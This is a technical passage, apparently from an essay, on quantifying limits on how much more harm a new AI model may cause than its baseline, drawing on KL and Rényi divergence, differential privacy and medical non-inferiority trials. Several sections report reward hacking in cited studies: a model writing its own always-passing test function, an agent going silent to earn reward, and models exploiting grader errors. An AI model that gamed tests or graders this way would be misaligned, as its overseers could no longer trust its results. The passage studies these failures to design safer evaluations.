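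Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The first proof uses a training procedure that builds a lookup table mapping each work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, to its full text. When a user describes the ideas of a book, the model whose half of the data contains the book outputs it with certainty. The other model has no entry for the book and generates ordinary text, but like most language models it gives every possible text some tiny probability. Suppose it gives the book a probability of 2^−1000. The book is the only output that both models could produce, so scaling up raises its probability in the final model from 2^−1000 to 1.

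The inequality still holds in this case, but it is useless. The ratio is 2^1000 and the baseline's chance of copying is 2^−1000, so the inequality only shows that the chance of copying is at most 1. The bound is useful only when the ratio is small, but the ratio depends on the prompt, and nothing in the construction caps it. The variant without abstention gives up the protection that consensus sampling would provide here. With the same two models and s = 1, consensus sampling would almost always abstain, because it stops after R rounds and does not scale up whatever overlap is left.

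Cohen's second proof shows that a small ratio on every prompt is not enough either. Suppose the baseline answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the candidate answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of its training data. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the baseline, which meets a limit of one bit, but a user who asks for every bit in order gets the entire dataset. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the candidate could still give the correct bit about 54% of the time, and the user could recover the data by repeating each question many times and taking the majority answer. A limit on the ratio for single answers does not carry over to what a user assembles from many of them, as in the example of the trader who makes six risky trades.

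Both proofs use training procedures designed to fail. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings, but a developer cannot rely on the definition alone.

Cohen proposes comparing what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts, with what the same user would have produced using a model that never had access to the work. If no copyrighted work influences more than one item in the training data, training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the model, keeps the chance of copying to at most about e^ε × N × β. ε is the privacy setting (lower is stricter), N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data, and β is the user's chance of copying without access.

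This limit still holds over repeated prompts, but the ratio is far larger. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the ratio is about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. The chance of copying is at most about 3% if β is one in a billion, but if β is one in a million, the bound is above 1 and gives no guarantee.

### Harm rates and success rates

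All of these ratios apply to the probability of something bad. A similar-looking ratio on the success rate can permit far more harm. Suppose a baseline answers safely 99.9% of the time, and a candidate passes if its rate of safe answers is at most 1% lower in relative terms. The lowest passing rate is 0.99 × 99.9%, or about 98.9%, so the harm rate can rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, an 11-fold increase.

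If r is the permitted relative drop in the success rate, the limit on success is 1 − p1 ≥ (1 − r) × (1 − p0). Solving for p1 gives

p1 ≤ p0 + r × (1 − p0).

When p0 is small, this is almost exactly an additive limit with a margin of r and has the same weakness near zero. With r = 0.01, the permitted increases are as follows.

| Baseline harm rate p0 | Highest p1 that passes | Multiple of the baseline |
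|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 1.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.01099 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 10,001 |

On the extremism test in OpenAI's GPT-5 addendum, disallowed answers rose by more than a multiplicative limit of 1.1 would allow. But acceptable answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a relative drop of 0.9%, which a 1% limit on the relative drop in acceptable answers would allow.

Requiring a fixed share of the baseline's successes suits ordinary quality, where each lost success does little harm. Conservative bandits, learning algorithms that must keep earning a set share of a baseline's reward, use this kind of limit. Vyas and colleagues point out that a 1% loss of quality may be tolerable in many settings, but a model that outputs copyrighted material 1% of the time very likely is not.

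A policy that allows safety to become "1% worse" could refer to the harm rate or the rate of safe answers. For a service with 10 million conversations a week and a harm rate of 0.1%, a 1% relative increase in the harm rate adds 100 harms a week, while a 1% relative drop in the rate of safe answers adds 99,900.

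## Limits on how far a model may move from its baseline

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. To guard against this, developers commonly penalise or cap the model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the practice as ubiquitous.

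The reference model is the baseline here, and the fine-tuned model is the candidate. With P0(y) and P1(y) as their probabilities of giving output y, the divergence is

KL = sum over all y of P1(y) × ln(P1(y) / P0(y)).

Like a cap on max-divergence, a cap of κ nats on KL (one nat is about 1.44 bits) requires no definition of harm. But because KL is an average, a rare harm adds little to it even when the harm becomes thousands of times more common.

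### What a KL cap promises about rare harm

To turn the cap into a limit on the harm rate, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. By the data-processing inequality, merging outputs into groups can never increase the divergence, so the two groups must also satisfy the cap:

p1 × ln(p1 / p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)) ≤ κ

Splitting the logarithms turns the left side into

p1 × ln(1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln(1/(1 − p0)) − h,

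where h = −p1 × ln p1 − (1 − p1) × ln(1 − p1) is the entropy of the two outcomes. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it. The entropy is at most ln 2, so we can replace h with ln 2. Rearranging gives

p1 ≤ (κ + ln 2) / ln(1/p0).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses the same two steps to prove limits on how well any statistical method can perform.

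With κ = 1 and p0 at one in a million, the formula gives a maximum harm rate of 1.69 / 13.8, or about 12.3%. Solving the two-outcome inequality exactly gives 9.5%. A service with 10 million conversations a week could therefore go from 10 harms to about 950,000 and stay within the cap. A max-divergence cap of 1 would allow only about 27, because it limits the increase to a factor of e, or about 2.7.

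A candidate can reach 9.5%, but only by producing the harmful outputs about 95,000 times as often as the baseline does and keeping the harmless ones in the same proportions to one another. The log ratio for the harmful outputs is then about 11.5, but they have only 9.5% of the weight in the average, so they contribute 1.09 nats. The harmless outputs become slightly less likely and contribute −0.09 nats.

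Rényi divergence lies between KL and max-divergence. It has an order λ, and a higher order gives more weight to large ratios. It approaches KL as λ falls to 1 and max-divergence as λ grows without limit. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, gives the corresponding limit on the probability of any bad outcome when the Rényi divergence is at most κ:

p1 ≤ (e^κ × p0)^((λ − 1)/λ)

At order 2, this is √(e^κ × p0). The table shows the highest harm rate that each kind of cap permits at κ = 1, using the exact calculation for KL and Mironov's formula for Rényi divergence.

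| Baseline harm rate p0 | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 5.2% | 0.27% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 0.16% | 2.7 in a million |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 0.0052% | 2.7 in a billion |
| One in a trillion | 4.3% | 0.00016% | 2.7 in a trillion |

A KL cap preserves very little of the baseline's safety, because the harm rate it permits falls only with the logarithm of the baseline's harm rate, p0. Cutting p0 from one in a million to one in a trillion only roughly halves the permitted rate. For a cap of 1 nat to guarantee a harm rate below one in a thousand, the baseline would have to cause harm less than once in 10^438 uses.

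A tighter cap helps, but guaranteeing that a harm rate of one in a million rises by no more than half would require a κ of about 0.0000001 nats, which leaves almost no room for training to change anything. Any finite KL cap keeps the probability of a harm at zero if the baseline can never cause it, but language models normally give every text a nonzero probability.

A limit on KL divergence also implies an additive limit on the change in harm rate. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses the fact that the harm rates of two models differ by at most the square root of KL/2. This bound is 71 percentage points at 1 nat and 7 points at 0.01 nats. For a baseline harm rate of one in a million, however, an exact calculation at 0.01 nats gives a maximum harm rate of 0.16%.

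### Caps per token and per prompt

The figures above assume that κ covers everything the model writes in one use. Once κ reaches ln(1/p0), the cap permits harm every time. For a baseline harm probability of one in a million, that limit is 13.8 nats. Even a cap of 0.01 nats per token exceeds it over an answer of 1,400 tokens, where the total allowed is 14 nats.

Averaging over prompts creates a similar gap. If the limit on the average is 0.14 nats, the candidate can diverge from the baseline by 14 nats on one prompt in a hundred and match it on the rest. It could then cause harm every time on those prompts, even if the baseline did so only once in a million.

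Developers also cannot compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because there are too many possible texts. They estimate it from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* explains. If a harm becomes a hundred times more common, rising from one in a million answers to one in 10,000, the true KL increases by only about 0.0004 nats, and a sample of a few thousand answers would probably miss that increase.

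### Baselines that imitate people

A reference model is often trained to imitate people by predicting what they write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a model close to such an imitator does not keep it close to the people themselves.

Suppose the people being imitated would never take a certain harmful action. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule the action out, so it might give it a probability of one in a million. A candidate whose divergence from the imitator is capped at 1 nat could take the action up to 9.5% of the time. Its divergence from the people would then be infinite, because it does something they never do.

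The paper's main theorem concerns new situations and assumes an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some unprecedented event, and after that do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, this explanation fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so the imitator can give it less weight only because it is longer. Each extra bit of length adds at most about 0.69 nats to how far a candidate must move from the imitator to switch to the reward-seeking behaviour. If the limit allows that much movement, the candidate can get nearly the maximum reward, however safely the people behaved. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

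Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with an agent built on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They first tried a fixed penalty per token for moving away from the baseline, but it no longer restrained the agent once the agent had found a high-reward strategy. A penalty large enough to restrain it kept it from learning at all. They therefore set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

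When allowed to move 20 nats from its baseline, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of that movement came at the start, because once a conversation has gone silent, the baseline model, Mixtral, also predicts more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Even the 10-nat agent lost 85% of its comparisons.

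Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The idealised imitator cannot be built, and the researchers say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak for a direct test. But the experiment shows that a model can use up its KL allowance early on and then behave very differently from the baseline while adding little to the KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability in any plausible model of the people it imitates, and asks for help when those models disagree. If the true model is among them, a cap measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The cap would rule out anything the people would never do, but a KL cap would still be as weak as in the table for things they do rarely. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for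 a large language model.

### KL penalties in recent training

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that KL penalties reduce reward hacking, but often by preventing the model from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, 49.8% of its responses combined this cheat with an incorrect solution. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

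The benefit of a KL penalty also depends on the grader. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model as grader, training gave much better results with the penalty than without it. With a pessimistic reward model, training worked better without the penalty. This supports using a KL penalty when the grader is easy to exploit, though it also suggests that fixing the grader may sacrifice less performance.

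A penalty for moving away from the baseline can preserve bad behaviour. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced reward hacking, but a stronger KL penalty pulled the model back towards the baseline's mix of honest and hacked answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the baseline's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

Some developers now use the KL penalty sparingly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open model, says that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw no improvement from the penalty when training on scores from AI judges, and left it out by default.

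### Heavy-tailed rewards

A KL cap can fail completely when outcomes vary in size as well as frequency. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the baseline are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a candidate can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the baseline as close to zero as you like. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

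The candidate model is built from the baseline by raising the probability of exceeding a very high reward t to c/t, for some constant c. Outcomes above t keep their relative probabilities, as do outcomes below it. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because the candidate gets at least t about c/t of the time. Its KL divergence from the baseline is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the baseline's probability of exceeding t. If the baseline's reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

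Suppose rewards under the baseline exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes their average 2. Let c be 100.

| Threshold t | Baseline's chance of exceeding t | Candidate's chance | Candidate's average | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 202 | 0.0017 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10 million | 202 | 0.0000024 |

If rewards instead exceeded t with probability e^−t, ln(1/q) would equal t, and the KL divergence would stay near c nats however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails like this one, a KL cap does bound the average reward, which approaches the baseline's average as the cap goes to zero.

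In training, the extreme rewards may be grading errors. If the true value of answers is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a candidate can get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the baseline, even though its answers are no better. The theorem also applies to a heavy-tailed loss, whose average could rise from $2 to $202 under a cap of 0.002 nats.

Kwa and colleagues caution that the theorem proves only that such candidates exist, and training may never find them. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of these reward models overrated. The baseline was so unlikely to write the best one they found that using it 1% of the time would move the model 13 nats from the baseline and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward prevents the problem but can introduce others. For example, a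 trading agent whose rewards are clipped has no reason to avoid a huge loss.

They still expect problems where developers hold KL divergence at a fixed value and keep optimising, because making a rare exploit more extreme may then raise the reward more than improving ordinary answers would. Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either, because the errors may be related to the true quality of the answers.

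### Rényi limits for heavy tails

The shift that barely raises KL produces a large Rényi divergence. In the first row of the table above, KL is 0.0017 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 3 is 13.8 and the max-divergence is 18.4. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 restores a bound on the average reward.

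Their theorem takes one prompt at a time and assumes that rewards under the baseline are sub-Weibull. Roughly, this means that the chance of a reward differing from its average by more than t is at most 2e^(−(t/C)^θ), where C sets the scale and θ the heaviness of the tail. A θ of 2 corresponds to tails like those of a normal distribution, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. If D is the Rényi divergence, then

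rise in average reward ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + K)^(1/θ) + 2),

where K depends only on θ and the order. The bound is finite but loose. Even at D = 0, when the candidate is identical to the baseline, it allows a rise of more than 2C.

The assumption excludes power laws such as the 1/t² example, whose tails are heavier than those of any sub-Weibull distribution. A Rényi limit can still bound the average reward in such cases if its order λ is high enough. By Hölder's inequality, it does so whenever the baseline average of the reward raised to the power λ/(λ − 1) is finite. Order 2 fails in the example because the average squared reward is infinite. At order 3, a cap of 1 keeps the average reward below 5, whereas it could reach 202 with almost no KL divergence. A developer therefore has to know something about the tail before choosing the order.

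Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. They saw a similar difference with unaltered rewards, which became heavy-tailed when a model learned to exploit a reward model with nonsensical strings of tokens.

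Part of the improvement may come from stricter training overall. The experiments used the same weight for every penalty, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties for a given change in the model were at least as large as the KL penalty.

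## Margins that change with the baseline

An additive limit can be too loose when the baseline harm rate is low, and a multiplicative limit can be too loose when the rate is high. Anyone who chooses the limit before knowing the baseline rate may permit far more harm than they intended. Medical researchers face this problem in non-inferiority trials.

### Non-inferiority trials

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. Researchers run one when the new treatment has another advantage, such as a lower cost or fewer side effects. They randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or the new one (the candidate) and count bad outcomes in each group. The group given the standard treatment is the control group, which serves as the baseline. Before the trial, the researchers fix a margin, the smallest loss they would consider unacceptable.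 The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, lies below the margin.

The OVIVA trial compared antibiotic pills with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The researchers expected intravenous treatment to fail in 5% of patients. They were willing to accept a failure rate of up to 10% with pills, because patients could go home sooner. That margin can be expressed as a difference of 5 percentage points or a ratio of 2.

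The same data can pass a margin set as a difference and fail one set as a ratio. In *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025) imagine a trial with 400 patients in each group, with 20 failures in the control group and 24 in the new treatment group. The difference is 1 percentage point and its confidence interval extends to 4.2, so the new treatment passes a 5-point margin. The ratio is 1.2, but its interval extends to 2.14, so the treatment fails a margin of 2. These data would fit true rates of 3% and 7%, for example, which are less than 5 points apart even though the second is more than double the first.

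A larger problem arises when the control group's true rate differs from the expected one. OVIVA's expected rate of 5% came from a pilot at one specialist centre, but the overall failure rate across 29 centres was 12.5%. With that rate, a 5-point margin would allow a failure rate of 17.5% with pills, and a ratio of 2 would allow 25%. The researchers chose to allow 20%.

A wrong guess about the control rate also changes the trial's power, which is the chance that a new treatment passes if it is as good as the old one. At a control rate of 12.5%, White and colleagues calculate that power falls from the planned 90% to below 60% with the 5-point margin, but rises to almost 100% in a trial designed around the ratio. This happens because estimates of a difference become noisier as the rate rises towards 50%, while estimates of a ratio become more precise (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020,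 *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*). When the control rate is lower than expected, a trial using the fixed difference gains power and one using the ratio loses it.

The extra power can be misleading. In ISAR-SAFE, a heart-drug trial, the event rate in the control group was much lower than expected. The new treatment easily met the fixed-difference margin, but the data were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, and the researchers did not conclude that the treatment was non-inferior.

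Such cases are common in cardiology. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, found that 66 of 88 trials used a fixed difference, and that control rates were typically 17% below expectations. For 48 comparisons, they recalculated the margin to keep the ratio it implied at the expected rate. The verdict changed in 11, and in 10 of those the new treatment went from passing to failing. In one trial, the researchers expected a control rate of 25% and allowed the new treatment's rate to be up to 15 points higher. The control rate was actually 4.8%, so the margin allowed a rate of up to 19.8%, about four times the control rate.

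Another way to check a fixed difference is to divide 1 by it, which gives the number of patients treated for each extra harm if the new treatment is worse by the full margin. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* (Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a trial of breathing support in infants, where a margin of 15 percentage points allowed about one extra infant in seven to need a breathing tube. The new treatment did better than the old one, but a worse one could have passed.

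### The non-inferiority frontier

Quartagno and colleagues propose that researchers choose a margin in advance for every control rate they might find. These margins form a curve called the non-inferiority frontier. On a graph with the control rate p0 along the bottom and the new treatment's rate p1 up the side, the new treatment counts as non-inferior at every point below the curve. A fixed difference of 5 percentage points is a line that far above the line where the rates are equal. A fixed ratio of 2 is a steeper line through the origin, which crosses the fixed-difference line at p0 = 5%.

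Their own frontier runs between the two. It keeps the following difference constant:

asin(√p1) − asin(√p0)

Here asin is the arcsine, the inverse of the sine function. On this scale, random variation in a measured rate barely depends on the rate itself, so the trial keeps roughly the same power whatever the control rate is. For OVIVA, the curve gives a limit of 19.5%, close to the 20% that the researchers chose on clinical grounds.

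The table shows the highest acceptable rate for the new treatment under four frontiers that all allow 10% when the control rate is 5%. The last column is White and colleagues' example of the SAFE ("smooth away from expected") frontier.

| Control rate p0 | Difference of 5 points | Ratio of 2 | Arcsine | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 16.5% | 18% |

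The arcsine frontier is a reasonable compromise at these rates, but not for rare harms. As the baseline p0 approaches zero, the limit levels off at about 0.92%, so a harm rate of one in a million could rise more than 9,000-fold without exceeding it. To use the frontier for rare harms, a developer would have to fix the curve at a much lower point, such as a limit of two in a million for a baseline of one in a million.

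The arcsine frontier also needs a larger trial than a fixed difference. In *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* (2023), Quartagno, Chan and colleagues developed an alternative that needs a smaller trial. They developed it for D3, a trial of a two-drug treatment for children with HIV. D3's funding was already fixed, and its design had an expected control rate of 12% and a margin of 10 points. Together with clinicians, they kept the 10-point margin for control rates of 9% or more, and chose 8 points at 5% and 5 points at 1%. A smooth curve connects these margins.

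Suppose the virus returns in 2 of 166 children in the control group and 9 of 166 in the new-treatment group. The confidence interval for the difference has an upper limit of 8 percentage points, so the new treatment would pass the original margin despite 4.5 times as many failures. It would fail the SAFE margin, which is 5.2 points at that control rate.

Choosing the margin from the trial's own data makes it easier for a bad treatment to pass by luck. So whenever the margin changes, the D3 researchers use a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 2.5%, which keeps the chance of passing a treatment exactly at the limit to about 3%. They also tried a frontier with steps, where the margin drops abruptly at certain control rates, but no usable significance level controlled the errors. With steps, one or two extra failures in the control group can shift the margin by several points.

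The 2025 guidance by White and colleagues, published in *BMJ Medicine*, advises researchers to state in advance whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. To decide, they can consider what rate would be unacceptable if the control rate were slightly different. With a control rate of 3%, for example, an answer of 8% would suggest a fixed difference, and 6% a fixed ratio. Researchers should also plan who may change the margin, when, and on what evidence, which may include the control rate but not the new treatment's results.

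If clinical reasons do not settle the choice, White and colleagues consider it reasonable to pick the form that needs fewer patients, which for harmful outcomes is usually the fixed difference. That advice would be risky for rare AI failures, because a fixed difference can permit a very large relative increase when the baseline rate is low. Greco and colleagues suggest that requiring both margins may be safest, since the stricter one would then apply at every baseline rate.

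### A ratio plus a small margin

The definition of differential privacy, which Cohen proposed using against copying, combines a ratio and a margin in one formula:

p1 ≤ e^ε × p0 + δ

Here p1 is the probability of some outcome when the data include a particular person's record, and p0 is its probability when another record replaces that one. The limit must hold for every possible set of outcomes. The factor e^ε is the ratio R, so ε = 0.405 corresponds to R = 1.5. The limit is purely multiplicative when δ = 0 and additive when ε = 0.

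The ratio sets the limit for outcomes that are fairly common under the baseline, and δ sets it for those that almost never happen. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) uses typical settings: ε = 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 1.11, and a δ that becomes negligible as the number of people in the data grows.

Even a tiny δ makes some tasks possible that a pure ratio rules out. Suppose a company wants to publish a list of real search queries, and each person has typed one. A query that nobody typed has zero probability of appearing on the list. If one person types it, the probability permitted under a pure ratio is still zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The same holds for each additional person, so the company could never publish any query, even one that a million people had typed.

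With a positive δ, the first person raises the permitted probability to δ. While the probability is small, each further person multiplies it by e^ε and adds another δ. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) prove in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* that raising the probability as far as the privacy limit allows at each step is optimal when each person contributes one item. If e^ε = 2 and δ is one in a million, a query typed by 10 people can appear with a probability of 0.1%, and one typed by 19 people with a probability of 52%.

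*Private Learning and Sanitization* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) gives another case, in which a machine learning algorithm has to learn which one of 2^d possible values is special. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d under a pure ratio, but does not depend on d when a fixed positive δ is allowed.

The drawback is that when p0 = 0, the formula allows p1 to be as high as δ. If the baseline never reveals a patient's diagnosis, the candidate may still reveal it with probability up to δ. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a study of how to choose these numbers on economic grounds, describes a program that publishes one complete record at random from a database of N people. The program meets the limit with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, because each person's record has only a 1/N chance of appearing. Yet it exposes somebody every time it runs, so δ has to be much smaller than 1/N.

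The same study extends the formula to costs. If W is the highest possible cost of an outcome, then

E[L1] ≤ e^ε × E[L0] + δ × W.

δ applies to the worst possible loss, W, rather than to the baseline's average loss, as the ratio does. If δ is one in a million and W is $1 billion, the δ term alone permits an expected loss of $1,000 per use. If W has no upper limit, the formula doesn't limit the expected loss.

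*Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) calls it misleading to read δ as the probability that the ratio guarantee fails, as people often do, because in the worst case that probability can be higher than δ. Suppose the ratio is 2 and δ is 0.0001. The baseline produces a certain output with probability 0.001, and the candidate produces it with probability 0.0021. This meets the limit exactly, since 2 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0021. But the candidate exceeds the ratio of 2 on this output, which it produces with a probability 21 times δ.

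A single pair of ε and δ also gives little information about the overall risk. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that every method satisfies a whole curve of pairs, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines privacy with a curve instead of a pair. A developer could similarly require two pairs at once, such as a ratio of 1.5 with a δ of one in 100,000, and a ratio of 10 with a δ of one in 100 million. When p0 = 0, the second pair limits p1 to one in 100 million. When p0 = 0.001, the first pair limits it to 0.00151.

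Vyas and colleagues prove that a cap on KL divergence also implies the mixed form when the log ratio between the two models stays close to its average except with probability δ. A cap of k bits then gives a limit with a ratio slightly above 2^k and an additive term of δ. A KL cap alone does not guarantee that δ is small. When a cap of 1 nat let the harm rate rise from one in a million to 9.5%, a limit with a modest ratio would have needed a δ of about 9.5% to cover the increase.

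### An illustrative release rule

The rule below is an illustration of how an AI developer could use a frontier. The operator of the service with 10 million conversations a week decides that 100 harms a week of one mild kind are tolerable whatever the baseline. Above that level, a new model may cause harm at most 1.5 times as often as the old one:

p1 ≤ the larger of 1.5 × p0 and 0.00001

The fixed cap applies when p0 is below about 6.7 in a million, and the ratio applies above that.

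| Baseline harm rate p0 | Part that applies | Highest p1 that passes | Baseline harms a week | Most harms a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Cap | 0.00001 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | Ratio | 0.00015 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.002 | Ratio | 0.003 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

At a baseline of one in a million, the rule keeps total harm tolerable but allows it to rise tenfold, so it doesn't guarantee that the new model is as safe as the old one. At one in 10,000, the rule limits the increase to half the baseline, or 500 extra cases a week. At one in 500, the limit is still half the baseline, but that allows 10,000 extra cases a week.

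The operator could fix this by also limiting the increase to 1,000 harms a week, which would lower the highest passing rate in the last row from 0.003 to 0.0021. A fixed cap of 0.001 would work less well for high baselines, because it would block a model that cut the harm rate from 0.002 to 0.0015 and leave the more harmful model in service.

The mixed form gives nearly the same limits. With p1 ≤ 1.5 × p0 + 0.00001, the rule would allow at most 115, 1,600 and 30,100 harms a week. Under either version, the fixed part adds up if the operator applies the rule separately to many kinds of harm. With fifty kinds and a fixed part of 100 for each, the fixed parts alone could allow 5,000 harms a week, whereas limiting each kind to 1.5 times its baseline also limits the total to 1.5 times its baseline.

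The cap can also fail if each model becomes the baseline for the next. The weekly total can rise from 10 to 100, then to 150 and 225. Medical researchers call this "boiling frog" dynamic "biocreep".

An AI developer can often estimate p0 from the model already in service and fix the limit before testing the candidate, so the same data do not have to both set the limit and decide the result. Researchers in a trial lack this advantage because they measure both groups at the same time. An error in p0 still matters where the ratio applies, because doubling the estimate doubles the limit, but a small error does not change the limit where the cap applies. The limit does not jump between the two parts because they meet at the same value.

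## Proving that a limit is met when harm is rare

A developer who adopts a limit has to show that a new model meets it, and a stricter limit requires more evidence. When the old and new models both cause harm once in a million conversations, 3,000 test conversations can be enough to certify an additive limit of 0.001. A multiplicative limit of 1.5 requires about 75 million conversations with each model.

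### Tests that find little or no harm

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and none of them causes harm. The harm rate may still be above zero, because a model with a harm rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of the same clean result. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n conversations finds no harm, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below about 0.001 therefore takes 3,000 conversations without harm, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. Raising the confidence level requires comparatively few extra conversations. At 99.9%, the 3 becomes 6.9, so with 2.3 times as many conversations a developer could test for fifty kinds of harm at that level and be 95% sure of all fifty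 results together.

If the test finds some harms, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning. Its upper limit is the harm rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding that many harms or fewer. For 12 harms in 100,000 conversations, the upper limit is 19.4 per 100,000. The usual shortcut, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, fails when harms are very few. If the test finds no harms, the shortcut gives an interval from zero to zero.

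If one of 3,000 test conversations causes harm, the upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 0.0016, compared with 0.001 if none do. The developer can't keep testing until the model passes, because every extra check gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. The test plan has to set the number of conversations, or the rule for extending the test, in advance.

### How much testing each limit needs

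An additive or multiplicative limit compares two models, so the developer normally tests both. Suppose their true harm rates are both p. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of certifying a candidate that breaks the limit, and an 80% chance of certifying this one, which is as safe as the baseline. The number of conversations needed with each model is then roughly

additive limit: n = 12.4 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

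multiplicative limit: n = 12.4 × (1 − p) / (p × (ln R)²).

The 12.4 is 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The 2 is there because chance affects both models' results.

| True harm rate of both models | Conversations per model, R = 1.5 | Conversations per model, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 7,400 | 122,000 |
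| 0.1% | 75,000 | 12,400 |
| One in a million | 75 million | 3,000 (candidate only) |

When harm is rare, proving that the multiplicative limit is met takes enough conversations to produce about 75 harms with each model, so the rarer the harm, the more conversations are needed. Loosening the ratio to 2 would lower the requirement to 26 harms per model, while a ratio of 1.1 would raise it to about 1,360.

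The last entry for the additive limit comes from the rule of three, because the formula doesn't work when the expected number of harms is close to zero. After 3,000 conversations with no harm, the candidate's harm rate is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. It is therefore also below p0 + 0.001, whatever p0 is, so the baseline doesn't need testing.

When harm is rare, the additive limit takes little testing to certify because it rules out so little. In the service with 10 million conversations a week, it would let harms rise from 10 a week to about 10,000, while the multiplicative limit would let them rise only to 15. To tell 15 harms a week from 10, the developer needs 75 million test conversations with each model, which is as many as the service handles in seven and a half weeks.

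An additive limit that allows the same 15 harms a week has a δ of 0.0000005, and certifying it takes about 50 million conversations per model. The number of conversations needed therefore depends mostly on the size of the increase that the test has to rule out. A margin derived from a harm budget can require many conversations for the same reason. With the margin of one in 10 million for the billion-conversation service, even a candidate that never fails needs 30 million conversations to pass.

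If the baseline has been in service long enough for its harm rate to be known precisely, the test needs no new baseline conversations and about half as many candidate conversations as it otherwise would, or 38 million in the last row of the table.

### When the baseline shows no harm

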